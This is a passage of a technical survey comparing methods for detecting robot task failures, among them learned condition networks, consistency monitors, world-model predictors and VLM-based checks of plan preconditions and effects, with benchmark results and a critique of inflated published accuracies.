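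Sliwowski and Lee tested the network on two sets of recordings, keeping 30% of each out of training. One set has 235 demonstrations of a Baxter robot pushing, placing and pouring. The other has 544 demonstrations of a robot arm doing bartending tasks, 138 of them failures. The table shows the accuracy of failure detection:

| Detector | Baxter | Bartending |
|---|---|---|
| ConditionNET | 89% | 97% |
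| CLIP features with a small trained classifier | 81% | 86% |
| FinoNet, which is not told the action | 79% | 74% |
| ViLBERT, asked about individual predicates | 62% | 76% |

The comparison with ViLBERT is weak evidence about current VLMs, because ViLBERT is an early model and the team did not train it on their recordings. It could often answer questions about how objects were arranged, but not about whether the robot was holding something. ConditionNET had the advantage of training on the robots and tasks used in the test, and its paper reports that it generalizes poorly to unfamiliar robots.

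ConditionNET's speed is a stronger argument. It has about 30 million parameters and judged six actions in 21 milliseconds, whereas a three-billion-parameter VLM took 1.5 seconds and ChatGPT-4 took 14.1 seconds. Success detectors have since become much faster, but ConditionNET can still check far more camera images per second than they can.

Despite this speed, the system suspends its checks during the core of an action. A half-finished pour may match neither the precondition nor the effect, so the program that selects the robot's actions has nothing to compare the image with. In one experiment, a person pulled the robot while it was pouring and caused a spill. The network's output changed to "neither" during the disturbance, but the alarm came only after the core phase ended. In the box example, how soon the system detects a drop would depend on how the designer divides the task. If the walk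 is the preparation for "place the box", the network checks continuously that the robot is ready to place it and can detect a drop within moments. If the designer instead treats the walk as the core of "carry the box", the alarm can come only when the robot arrives. To reduce false alarms, the system also requires the same mismatch in eight consecutive images, a precaution that DoReMi's published algorithm lacks.

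People can't read the learned conditions, and the output "neither" doesn't show which condition is missing. Correcting the conditions requires labelling more recordings, as it does with a trained success detector.

### How much inconsistency is normal

Another way to avoid writing conditions is to measure something about successful runs and treat a large deviation as a sign of failure. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) does this with a monitor called Sentinel, which measures whether a policy's plans are consistent over time.

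Many policies produce a short sequence of future movements, called an action chunk, carry out the first part, and then produce a new chunk. Successive chunks overlap, so they contain two plans for the same moments. If one chunk steers the arm to the left of an obstacle and the next steers it to the right, the robot may hit the obstacle. A single disagreement can be harmless, though, because these policies choose partly at random between several good movements. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks at each step and measures the distance D between the two sets of plans. It adds up these distances during the run:

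η = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

The designer needs a threshold for η and can set it with successful runs alone. Suppose nine of them ended with the totals 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4.6, and the designer accepts false alarms in 20% of successful runs. With M runs and an accepted rate δ, the threshold is the total at position

⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is 3.8.

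If a tenth successful run is made under the same conditions, its total is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It exceeds 3.8 only if it is one of the two largest, which has a 20% chance. Because no distance is negative, η never falls, so a run that crosses the threshold at any time also ends above it. The 20% limit therefore applies to the whole run, however many checks it contains. This method is a form of conformal prediction and needs no assumption about how the totals are distributed.

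The formula needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a limit of 5%. With only nine runs, it would require the tenth total, which does not exist. Agia and colleagues set their thresholds at the 95th percentile, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot. With ten runs, the lowest limit the formula can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, and only for new runs under the same conditions, so a robot that succeeds in an unfamiliar kitchen may still set off an alarm. More importantly, the guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia and colleagues note that guaranteeing the detection of failures would require recordings of failures.

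A policy can also be perfectly consistent and wrong, for example if it steadily places a cover next to the object it should be covering. Sentinel therefore has a second check, in which a VLM receives the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. An alarm from either check counts. The table shows the share of failures recognised, followed by the share of successes recognised:

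| Task | Consistency check | VLM | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box, mostly erratic failures (simulated) | 99%, 94% | 77%, 91% | 100%, 87% |
| Cover an object, mostly steady failures (simulated) | 12%, 93% | 85%, 93% | 88%, 89% |
| Push a chair (real robot, 20 runs) | 80%, 90% | 90%, 100% | 100%, 90% |

The consistency check was almost useless in the task of covering the object, which shows how little a policy's behaviour can reveal about the state of the world. Combining the checks detected the most failures in all three tasks, but it also caused more false alarms than either check alone in both simulated tasks.

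The VLM results depended heavily on the model and the input. When GPT-4o received only one image of the box, it classified every successful attempt as a failure. With video, GPT-4o recognised 91% of successes on the box task but only 5% on the cover task. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cover task instead. GPT-4o took 14 seconds per answer on average, which is acceptable when a robot is making no progress but too slow when it is about to hit something.

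An engineer can read and edit the VLM's instructions but can adjust only a threshold in the consistency check, which tests whether the plans agree about as well as they did in successful runs. Both checks monitor an action while it runs, but neither specifies what should be true when the action ends.

Several other monitors examine the policy rather than the robot's surroundings. According to Navasardyan and colleagues, SAFE calculates a failure score from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. FAIL-Detect reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to single numbers and tests whether they look unusual. SAFE learns from successes and failures, while FAIL-Detect needs only successes. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines a consistency check that needs only one action chunk at a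 time with a measure of how far the VLA's internal signals are from those its training data produces. The two methods worked best on different tasks, so the combination was more dependable than either alone. Such monitors can be very fast because the policy has already done most of the computation. But they need access to the policy's workings or outputs, and Navasardyan and colleagues point out that scores based on internal signals become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions.

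### Predicting the next scene

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot makes a given movement. The world model's role is close to that of an action model, but it predicts a list of 1,408 numbers, called a latent representation, instead of statements such as "cup in hand". Each time the policy produces an action chunk, the world model uses recent camera images and the planned movements to predict the latent representation that should follow.

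Foresight passes this prediction and the earlier ones to a second network, which calculates a failure score. It does not compare the prediction with the next image. The second network learns which sequences of predictions tend to end in failure from complete runs that people or simulators have labelled as successes or failures. The labels do not mark when a run went wrong.

Only the threshold comes from successful runs, and it changes over time:

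threshold at time t = μ_t + q σ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful runs at that time, σ_t measures how much their scores vary, and q comes from a ranking like the one for Sentinel. If successful runs have an average score of 0.30 halfway through a task, with σ_t = 0.05 and q = 2, a score of 0.40 triggers an alarm. The same score might be normal later, during a difficult grasp.

Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight on three groups of simulated tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy, followed by the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success:

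| Monitor | Tabletop tasks, about 250 steps | Longer tabletop tasks, about 1,500 steps | Household tasks, about 8,600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | 0.94, 0.89 | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.76 |
| SAFE | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.74, 0.82 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| FAIL-Detect, adapted | 0.82, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.52, 0.54 |

Foresight leads clearly in balanced accuracy, but only slightly or not at all in the other measure. The changing threshold may explain part of this difference, since the other measure uses only the highest score in each run. The balanced accuracies are also probably somewhat too high for all three monitors, because Zhang and colleagues tried 15 accepted false-alarm rates for each monitor and kept the one with the best result, which was 20% for Foresight on household tasks. Choosing the rate this way requires recordings of failures, although the threshold formula does not.

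Each Foresight check takes about 184 milliseconds on a high-end graphics processor, and the world model takes up nearly all of that time. This is fast enough to run a check once per action chunk, so Foresight can monitor the robot during actions as well as between them. It also doesn't need access to the policy's internal signals, so in principle it can monitor a policy it wasn't trained on.

In a test with two policies on a real robot, a failure detector trained on one policy worked on the other in only one direction. A detector trained on runs by the policy π0.5 scored a random failure by another policy, ACT, higher than a random ACT success 94% of the time. A detector trained on ACT and tested on π0.5 did so 56% of the time, which is close to guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ACT-trained detector did poorly because it had never seen a robot recover from a mistake. The robot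 was supposed to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. After missing the lion, ACT tended to fail, whereas π0.5 sometimes picked up the banana and then went back for the lion, which a detector trained only on ACT could easily mistake for a failure.

If a written constraint had required the robot to pick up the lion first, an engineer could have deleted it. An engineer who uses Foresight sees only a rising score and has to work out from the video what caused it. To correct the mistake, the engineer has to collect more runs in which a robot recovers, label them as successes and retrain the detector.

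## Does naming the expected effects improve the check?

Foresight and the other learned monitors do not use a written action model. Another design keeps the model and replaces only the sensing. The planner supplies the preconditions and effects, as it did for Shakey, and a VLM decides whether each is true. With this design, researchers can test fairly directly what a monitor loses without written effects by running the same planner and VLM with and without the effects named in the questions.

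### From planning file to questions

DKPROMPT, the system behind the half-open cabinet example, handles each action in five steps:

1. It looks up the action's preconditions in the planning file.
2. A hand-written template turns each precondition into a question, so `inside(cup, cabinet)` becomes "Is cup inside cabinet?"
3. The VLM receives the questions together with one small image from the robot's camera. It answers each with "yes", "no" or "skip", and the prompt tells it to skip any question it isn't confident about.
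4. A "no" changes the stored description of the world, and an ordinary planner makes a new plan from the corrected description.
5. If there was no "no", the robot carries out the action, and the program then asks about the action's effects in the same way.

In the half-open cabinet case that Zhang and colleagues describe, the VLM answers "no" when asked whether the cabinet is open and whether the cup is visible, and it skips the question of whether the cup is inside. The program records the cabinet as closed, still assumes the cup is in it, and gets a new plan that starts with opening the cabinet again. Because a skipped question never stops the robot, the monitor tends to accept unclear pictures.

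DKPROMPT checks what Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call immediate expectations, so it would notice a vase on the table only when the robot was about to put the cup down. The planning file contains everything needed to compute a kernel and ask about the table earlier. This would require more questions per step, and Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

### The comparison with simpler questions

They tested the system in a household simulator on five tasks: boiling a cup of water in a microwave (12 steps in the initial plan), bringing in two empty bottles, cooking a frozen pie, storing firewood (8 steps each), and cutting a hard-boiled egg in half (4 steps). Each of the robot's ten actions could fail. Grasping and cutting each failed half the time, placing an object failed 20% of the time, and most other actions failed 10% of the time. While driving to an object, the robot also had a 10% chance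 of dropping whatever it was holding.

The rival monitors used the same kind of planner and the same VLM, GPT-4, but their questions contained only the action's name. One asked "Did the robot successfully <action>?" after each action, another asked whether the action was possible beforehand, and a third did both. Zhang and colleagues also ran DKPROMPT with only its effect questions and with only its precondition questions. Together, the six versions form a neat comparison, with average task completion over the five tasks:

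| Time of the check | Question names only the action | One question per effect or precondition |
|---|---|---|
| After each action | 51.8% | 53.0% (effects) |
| Before each action | 35.9% | 41.5% (preconditions) |
| Both | 54.0% | 66.5% (the full system) |

A planner that assumed every action worked had a completion rate of 17.1%. The full DKPROMPT did better on average than every method it was compared with, and it beat the version with both simple questions on each of the five tasks.

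The top row is the closest test of this section's question. When the robot checked only after an action, naming the effects raised completion by only about one percentage point. The 12.5-point advantage appears only when the robot checks both before and after, and it is uncertain because each version had only 15 to 30 runs per task. Across all tasks, DKPROMPT completed 67 of 101 runs, and the version with two simple questions completed 51 of 96. If the systems were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6% of the time.

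There is less doubt that checking both before and after each action helps. In the egg task, the robot has to find a knife, grasp it, find the egg and cut it. Ignoring navigation problems, the chances of a good grasp (0.5), no drop on the way (0.9) and a good cut (0.5) imply that a robot without any checks should succeed in roughly 23% of runs. It succeeded in 8 of 30. Precondition checks can detect an empty hand before the cut, but no step follows the cut, so they never check whether the egg is in two halves. With only these checks, the robot should succeed about half the time, and it succeeded in 11 of 20 runs. With effect checks as well, it succeeded in 15 of 20.

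*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), a later paper that repeats these ablation figures, gives a similar explanation. It says that effect checks matter most because failed grasps and cuts are so common in this simulator and show up only after execution. This is right for the final cut, but a failed grasp also becomes apparent when the next step requires the object to be in the robot's hand.

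Precondition checks help in a different way, by covering conditions that the last action was not supposed to change. For example, "knife in hand" is not an effect of driving to the egg, so a monitor that checks only effects would not check it when the robot arrives.

A trial on a real robot arm shows the same thing. The robot was supposed to put a container in the middle of a table and collect toys in it. It picked up a blue container, which then slipped out of the gripper and fell to the ground. Before the next step, placing the container, DKPROMPT queried the VLM with "Is the container in a robot's hand?" The answer was "no", and the planner sent the robot to find another container. An effect check right after the pick-up would have passed, since the robot was still holding the container. Later in the same run, the robot failed to pick up a toy eggplant, and the effect questions revealed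 that it was still on the table. This single demonstration illustrates which failures each check can catch, but it doesn't measure how often the checks succeed.

### What the VLM did not have to answer

GPT-4 sometimes contradicted itself. After the robot had picked up an apple, for instance, it might confirm both that the apple was on the table and that it was in the robot's hand. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked it about only some of the predicates:

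| Source of the answer | Predicates |
|---|---|
| The VLM | in view, open, closed, inside, on top of, on the floor, halved, cooked |
| The simulator, always correctly | in hand, hand empty, hot |
| Assumed true | switched on, filled, in the room, water available |

The middle row is a large concession, because grasping was one of the two least reliable actions and "in hand" is its most important effect. A real robot could get some of this information from its gripper, as Konečný and colleagues suggested for the mug, but not with perfect accuracy. The rival monitors had the same access to the simulator's answers, but it is unclear how a monitor that only asks "Did the robot successfully grasp the knife?" would use them. Some of DKPROMPT's advantage may therefore come from being able to use reliable data rather than from asking the VLM better questions.

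Because of the bottom row, the monitor can miss some failures. The simulator left a container partly filled in 5% of attempts, and the monitor could not detect this directly because it always assumed that "filled" was true. The simulator also had no people or other robots, so every problem came from the robot's own actions.

The choice of VLM mattered at least as much as the wording. DKPROMPT completed 44.0% of tasks with Gemini 1.5 in place of GPT-4, and 33.9% with Claude 3, which is less than GPT-4 achieved with the simple success question. All three models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the design would achieve today. The difference between question types is more likely to hold for newer models, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a recent one.

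Merler and colleagues criticize a further baseline, in which GPT-4 wrote the plan itself and completed only 2.2% of tasks. They point out that this planner was open-loop, meaning it wrote a plan once and never revised it, while DKPROMPT could replan after every mismatch. With half of all grasps failing, a planner that cannot replan has little chance, so the low score is weak evidence against planning without an action model. They also object that the tasks were private and the models closed-source. The open-loop objection does not affect the comparison between question types, since all of those monitors could replan.

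### When the same approach fails

Merler and colleagues built ViPlan to compare the two kinds of system on equal terms. In one, a VLM chooses the actions itself, and after every step it gets a new image and can revise its plan. The other works much like DKPROMPT. The VLM first fills in the truth value of every relevant predicate, then checks preconditions and effects as the robot acts. After a mismatch, it rechecks all the predicates, because a failed action may have had an effect that isn't on its list, such as knocking over a nearby bowl.

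There are 75 tasks in Blocksworld, where the robot rearranges coloured blocks in columns, and 75 in a simulated household. These are the average success rates of five open VLMs, from the revised version of the benchmark:

| Role of the VLM | Blocksworld | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Answers predicate questions for a planner | 46% | 5% |
| Chooses the actions itself | 9% | 34% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal, so it isn't peculiar to the open models.

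In Blocksworld, every block is in plain view, and the stronger VLMs were almost always right about which block was on which. The household robot sees only part of a room at a time, though the simulator gave both systems correct information about objects out of view. Even when an object is in view, the angle can make it hard to tell whether the robot can reach it or what it is next to. Even the best models were less than 90% accurate on the predicates "open", "reachable" and "next to", partly because these need interpretation, as the half-open door did.

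A single wrong answer from the VLM can prevent the robot from finishing its task. In one household task, the robot had to make sure that two windows were open. The VLM judged an open window to be closed, so the planner told the robot to open it, which was impossible. If the VLM keeps giving the same wrong answer, the robot can repeat this attempt forever. In a Blocksworld task, the VLM wrongly denied that an orange block was at the top of its column, and the planner then found no valid plan. Reminding the VLM of its earlier answers and the failed action didn't noticeably help.

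The direct planner's 34% doesn't show that it saw the house more clearly. Merler and colleagues replaced the camera images with a blank picture for one of the better models, InternVL3.5 38B. As a direct planner, it still solved 24% of household tasks, the same as with real images, and its success rate on the simplest ones rose from 44% to 64%. It could apparently solve these tasks using the written goal, the list of actions and the information about hidden objects. When the same model had to answer predicate questions about a blank picture, it solved no tasks in either setting. The household results therefore show that relying on a model to answer a planner's questions is risky when its answers are poor, but they don't show that the direct planner was good at detecting failures.

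### How small errors add up

An episode in ViPlan can require up to 120 predicate answers. If every answer had to be correct and errors were independent, the chance of getting through such an episode would be the accuracy to the power of 120:

| Accuracy per answer | Chance that all 120 are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0003% |
| 98% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 30% |
| 99.9% | 89% |

A VLM that scores very well on separate questions could therefore be nearly useless as a planner's perception system. This is the main argument against asking about each predicate separately.

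On the hard Blocksworld tasks, InternVL3.5 38B had an accuracy of 98% and actually solved 60% of them, far more than the 9% in the table. Many episodes need fewer than 120 answers, and not every wrong answer matters. For example, the model is asked which column is to the left of which, but no action depends on this. Checking all the predicates again after a mismatch can also correct an earlier mistake.

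Overall accuracy is a poor guide to success. The smaller InternVL3.5 8B was also right 98% of the time on the hard tasks but solved only 8% of them. Merler and colleagues' figures for individual predicates suggest a reason. On the medium tasks, the larger model solved 88% and the smaller one 36%. The smaller model was better at judging which block was on which (99% against 95%), but it was right only 82% of the time about whether a block was clear, meaning that nothing was on top of it. The larger model was right about this essentially every time. The robot can move a block only if it is clear, so mistakes about that predicate do the most harm.

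To improve a monitor that uses a VLM to check expected effects, a designer should find out which predicates the plans rely on and test the VLM on those, because an average score over all questions can hide the errors that stop the robot.

ViPlan tests planning and monitoring together, but in Blocksworld it hardly tests monitoring. Every legal move in the main Blocksworld experiment succeeds, so the effect checks have no failed actions to find, and a mismatch always means that the VLM has made a mistake, either now or earlier. The simulator also rejects illegal moves and reports each rejection to the system, which gives the system a perfectly reliable way to detect them without the VLM.

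In a smaller test, Merler and colleagues made 10% of the Blocksworld actions fail at random. With the predicate-based system, InternVL3.5 38B solved 100% of the simple tasks, 88% of the medium ones and 68% of the hard ones, compared with 100%, 88% and 60% when actions always worked. So the checks were good enough for the robot to recover from occasional failures in a setting where the VLM could see everything. They did not report how many of the failures the VLM recognised or how often it raised a false alarm.

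### Keeping the doubt

A VLM answers "yes" whether it is 55% or 99% sure. If the uncertain answers cause most of the problems, it makes sense to keep the probabilities. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) presents RoVLaP, a system that keeps them.

For each predicate, RoVLaP reads off the probabilities the VLM assigns to the answers "true", "false" and "null", where "null" means that the picture doesn't show enough to decide. If "null" is the most likely answer, the robot's belief stays as it was. Otherwise the program calculates p = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false)) and combines it with the existing belief:

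new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

Suppose the robot is 90% sure that the cabinet is open, or odds of 9 to 1, and a new image gives p = 0.4. The odds fall to 9 × 0.4/0.6 = 6 to 1, so the robot is still about 86% sure. A monitor that uses only yes-or-no answers would have counted the same image as a "no" and planned again. The robot's belief would fall below 50% only after six such images in a row.

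The program then collects the most likely states of the world until their combined probability reaches a threshold θ, and looks for a plan that works in all of them, called a conformant plan. If a bowl might be inside a cabinet, the robot opens the cabinet first, which does no harm if the bowl is elsewhere.

Monitors usually compare the expected state with the observed one. Azran and colleagues found this unsuitable because a VLM's answers can change drastically from one image to the next, which would cause constant replanning. Their robot instead replans when the states it planned for have become too improbable, when the next action may be impossible in one of those states, or when the plan has ended and the goal still isn't likely enough to be true.

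They tested RoVLaP with GPT-4.1 on ViPlan's household tasks after removing the free information about hidden objects:

| Difficulty | VLM chooses the actions | Hard yes-or-no answers | Probabilities (RoVLaP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20% | 40% | 87% |
| Medium | 7% | 21% | 57% |
| Hard | 33% | 0% | 67% |

On the hard tasks, RoVLaP called its planner about twice per task, while the system that treated every answer as certain called it about ten times. Such a large difference suggests that treating answers as certain caused much of the trouble in ViPlan's household tasks.

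The percentages cover only 38 tasks, from eight of the 16 task families, because the conformant planner sometimes never finished on the others. RoVLaP also differs from the method it was compared with in three ways (probabilities, a different planner and new rules for replanning), and no experiment tests them separately. For example, a robot whose plan works whether or not the bowl is hidden replans less often, even if its monitor is no better.

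Azran and colleagues prove that the true state will be among those the robot plans for if the errors in its beliefs add up to less than θ. If θ is 0.9 and each of 20 predicates is off by 0.04, the errors add up to 0.8 and the guarantee holds. If each is off by 0.05, they add up to 1.0 and the guarantee no longer applies, though the plan may still work. Errors therefore still add up across predicates, but the robot can now reduce them by looking repeatedly.

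They also prove that the robot will find a plan that works from the true state if it looks enough times. The proof assumes that the VLM leans towards the correct answer for every visible predicate in every image. If that were literally true, its yes-or-no answers would be correct too. I'm more worried about scenes that mislead the VLM in the same way each time. In one of their examples, a radio behind the gripper makes it look as if the robot is holding a book. The update formula treats each new image as independent evidence, so several similar pictures of that scene could turn a slight lean towards the wrong answer into near certainty.

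### Keeping the predicates without the action model

The written action model combines a vocabulary of predicates with a description of how each action changes them, but the two can be separated. *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026) keeps only the vocabulary. Its VLM turns an image or a text into a list of true predicates, in a fixed format that rules out invented objects and badly formed statements. The program tries each action in a simulator to find out what it would do. It then searches for a sequence of actions that makes all the goal predicates true, preferring states with fewer goal predicates left to satisfy.

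With the same inexpensive VLM, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Azirar and colleagues compared this with ViPlan's predicate-based system:

| ViPlan tasks | SYMBOLIZER | ViPlan's predicate-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple / medium / hard | 100% / 100% / 76% | 80% / 20% / 0% |
| Household, simple / medium / hard | 92% / 88% / 40% | 44% / 48% / 0% |

Explicit predicates can evidently be very useful even if nobody has written down any effects. But the household figures are weak evidence about vision, since SYMBOLIZER received the initial state and the goal of those tasks as text. When it had to read predicates from images, it made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Pro on photographs of real blocks. In a simulated kitchen with small objects, it scored 0.85 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.70 with Flash Lite. A score of 1 would mean that it listed every true predicate and no false ones.

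SYMBOLIZER also isn't a monitor. A task counts as solved if the search finds a valid plan, so nothing can go wrong during execution. But its design suggests that a monitor could get expectations without an effect list by simulating the action, noting which predicates change, and asking a VLM about those predicates after the robot acts. Azirar and colleagues don't try this. It would require a simulator similar enough to the actual kitchen, and if the monitor compared all the predicates instead of only the changed ones, it would have the same trouble with irrelevant plates as any monitor that uses state expectations.

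### A test of monitoring alone

None of these experiments measures how many failures a monitor recognises with and without named effects. They measure whether the robot completes its task or finds a plan, which also depends on the planner, how easily the robot can recover, and luck with the next grasp. DKPROMPT's 12.5-point advantage could equally come from noticing more failures or from recovering better after noticing the same ones, because "the knife is on the floor" is more useful to a planner than "the grasp failed". ConditionNET's comparison did measure detection, but it used an early VLM and didn't ask it a matching question about the whole action.

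A cleaner experiment would take the planner out. It would start with recordings of single actions, together with the plan each action belongs to and a written action model. People would label which effects actually occurred and whether the robot could go on to the next step. The recordings should include ordinary successes, missed effects, objects dropped between two steps, and side effects that appear on no list. One current VLM would then judge the same images under five conditions:

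| Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "Did the robot open the cabinet?" | Baseline |
| The same question, plus the next step of the plan | Shows whether context alone is enough |
| The same again, plus a list of the effects and the next preconditions, with one verdict | Isolates the benefit of naming them |
| A separate question about each effect and precondition, where any "no" counts as a failure | Isolates the benefit of splitting the question |
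| The baseline question in several wordings, where any "no" counts as a failure | Controls for the extra chances to answer "no" |

The last condition matters because a monitor that uses five questions will recognise more failures than one that uses a single question, even if the extra questions are no better. For the same reason, the researchers should report separately the shares of failures and successes recognised, and compare the monitors at the same false-alarm rate. The VLM would have to answer every question itself, including those about the robot's hand.

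About 1,000 recordings would be enough to detect a modest difference in accuracy. If two conditions disagreed on 200 of them and one was right in 120 of those cases, it would be four percentage points more accurate than the other. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Recovery would need a separate test, in which the monitor's verdicts should come from the human labels so that they are always correct. In one group of runs, the planner would receive only the verdict that the action had failed, and in the other it would also receive the predicate that was false. Any difference in task completion would then come from the extra information.

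## How reliable the verdicts are on unfamiliar recordings

A deployed robot has no human labels to correct its detector, and it usually handles objects in a room that the detector's developers never recorded. Most published scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform there because they come from a single collection of recordings, often the developers' own. Navasardyan and colleagues built FailBench to test detectors across many collections. They screened about 30 public collections, kept 14 (12 from real robots and two from simulators) and drew 2,197 attempts from them, including 1,176 failures.

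About three quarters of these failures happened while a policy or a human operator was trying to succeed. In most of the others, people made mistakes on purpose or researchers manufactured the failure afterwards. The team kept the original collectors' labels, inspected about a quarter of the recordings by hand, and replaced any recording whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

### Thirteen detectors on the same attempts

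The test covered six general VLMs, two VLMs trained for robotics but not for failure detection, and five specialised failure detectors. Each model received the instruction and the recording and had to classify the attempt as a success or a failure. The team used the developers' recommended prompt and settings where these existed. The table shows balanced accuracy. The average weights all sources equally and excludes one that contains only failures.

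| Detector | Type | Average | Lowest and highest source | Assembly tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58–0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49–0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54–0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53–0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detector | 0.63 | 0.50–0.85 | 0.53 |
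| RoboReward-8B | Failure detector | 0.62 | 0.48–0.82 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robotics | 0.61 | 0.49–0.75 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detector | 0.59 | 0.50–0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robotics | 0.54 | 0.43–0.70 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | General | 0.53 | 0.46–0.58 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.50 |
| I-FailSense | Failure detector | 0.50 | 0.43–0.64 | 0.49 |

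Even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the time. Error rates also varied widely between sources. Gemma 4 was wrong about 5% of the time on its easiest source and about 42% of the time on the assembly tasks, so a laboratory that had tested it only on the easiest source would expect far fewer errors than it would get on assembly. Simulated recordings were only about one percentage point easier than real ones on average, and the detectors ranked in nearly the same order on both.

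### What the special training was worth

Every specialised detector scored below every general VLM except the smallest. This could simply mean that the specialists started from weaker models, so Navasardyan and colleagues also ran each specialist's base model, the VLM that its developers had trained further:

| Detector | Base model | Detector's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | InternVL3-8B | 0.627 | 0.629 |
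| RoboReward-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| I-FailSense | PaliGemma2-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five models scored lower than their base models, but the gap is negligible for Guardian and I-FailSense. I-FailSense's base model was already close to guessing, so its score had little room to fall. Guardian nearly ties its base model because of two sources that its own developers created. Without them, Guardian scores 0.596 and its base model 0.639. RoboJev's training also brought no measurable gain on unfamiliar robots.

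Navasardyan and colleagues roughly reproduced Guardian's published scores on those two sources, measuring 0.74 and 0.85 against the published 0.77 and 0.85. But changing the input can greatly affect Guardian's accuracy. Pacaud and colleagues reported 86% accuracy for execution failures in RoboFail, where Guardian judged one step at a time. FailBench contains 30 whole kitchen episodes from the same collection, all of them failures, and Guardian recognised only nine as failures. The two test sets differ in other ways too, but a robot that follows an explicit plan has an advantage here because it knows where each step begins and ends.

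### A high score from one answer

RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to analyse and correct robot failures, has a published accuracy of 80.6% on real recordings, yet its balanced accuracy on a FailBench sample of the same source is 0.53. The reason is the mix of recordings. The published test had 960 failures and 244 successes, so a detector that always answered "failure" would score

960 / (960 + 244) = 79.7%

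On the FailBench sample, which has 30 of each, RoboFAC-7B recognised all 30 failures and only two successes. If it did equally well on the published mix, its accuracy would be

(960 × 30/30 + 244 × 2/30) / 1,204 ≈ 81.1%

This is almost exactly the published figure. The base model did better on the same 60 recordings, with a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

The ViFailback test set has the same problem. It contains 445 failures and 55 successes, so always answering "failure" scores 89.0%, while the published score of an ordinary Qwen model is 90.0%.

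A detector that scores well on a lopsided test can still be good, though. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on short recordings from the ViFailback collection, and all scored above 95%. The reported rates are consistent with a set of 406 failures and 49 successes, on which always answering "failure" would score 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 19 errors. Even if all 19 were false alarms, its balanced accuracy would still be about 0.81.

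### Do newer models do better?

Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and researchers have run similar tests on several later models. Chen tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on robots and laboratories that RoboJev had not trained on. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) used simulated attempts to pick up an object surrounded by clutter. Dong and colleagues also recorded two real two-armed robots doing 100 long tasks, which averaged 54 seconds each. The last two studies both tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google DeepMind model for robots. Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, describe it as significantly better at success detection than Gemini 3 Flash.

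| Recordings | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: 459 real attempts | Balanced accuracy | GPT-6.1 Sol 79%, GPT-6 Astra 78%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, Claude Opus 5.5 74% |
| Guru and colleagues: 611 simulated attempts | Balanced accuracy | Gemini 3.1 Pro 81%, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 56% |
| Dong and colleagues: 100 long real tasks, 57 of them failures | Plain accuracy | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 88%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 67% |

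Guru and colleagues asked the models to choose among success and four kinds of failure, and both Gemini models chose correctly about half the time. The table merges the four kinds of failure into one. The ranking of the two models reverses between the second and third rows, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of a good result in another, even for a model made for robots.

Chen's results look similar to FailBench's average, but the comparison is loose because Chen showed the four models only four pictures per attempt. The best sign of progress comes from ArmnetBench, a collection of attempts by low-cost robot arms that both studies used. GPT-6 Astra reached 93% on Chen's selection, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 71% and Gemma 4 reached 78% on FailBench's. However, Chen included seven policies, and FailBench included only the one with the highest success rate. A better policy may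 fail in less obvious ways, the effect that *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) is named after. Some of the 15-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemma 4 could therefore come from Chen's recordings being easier to judge.

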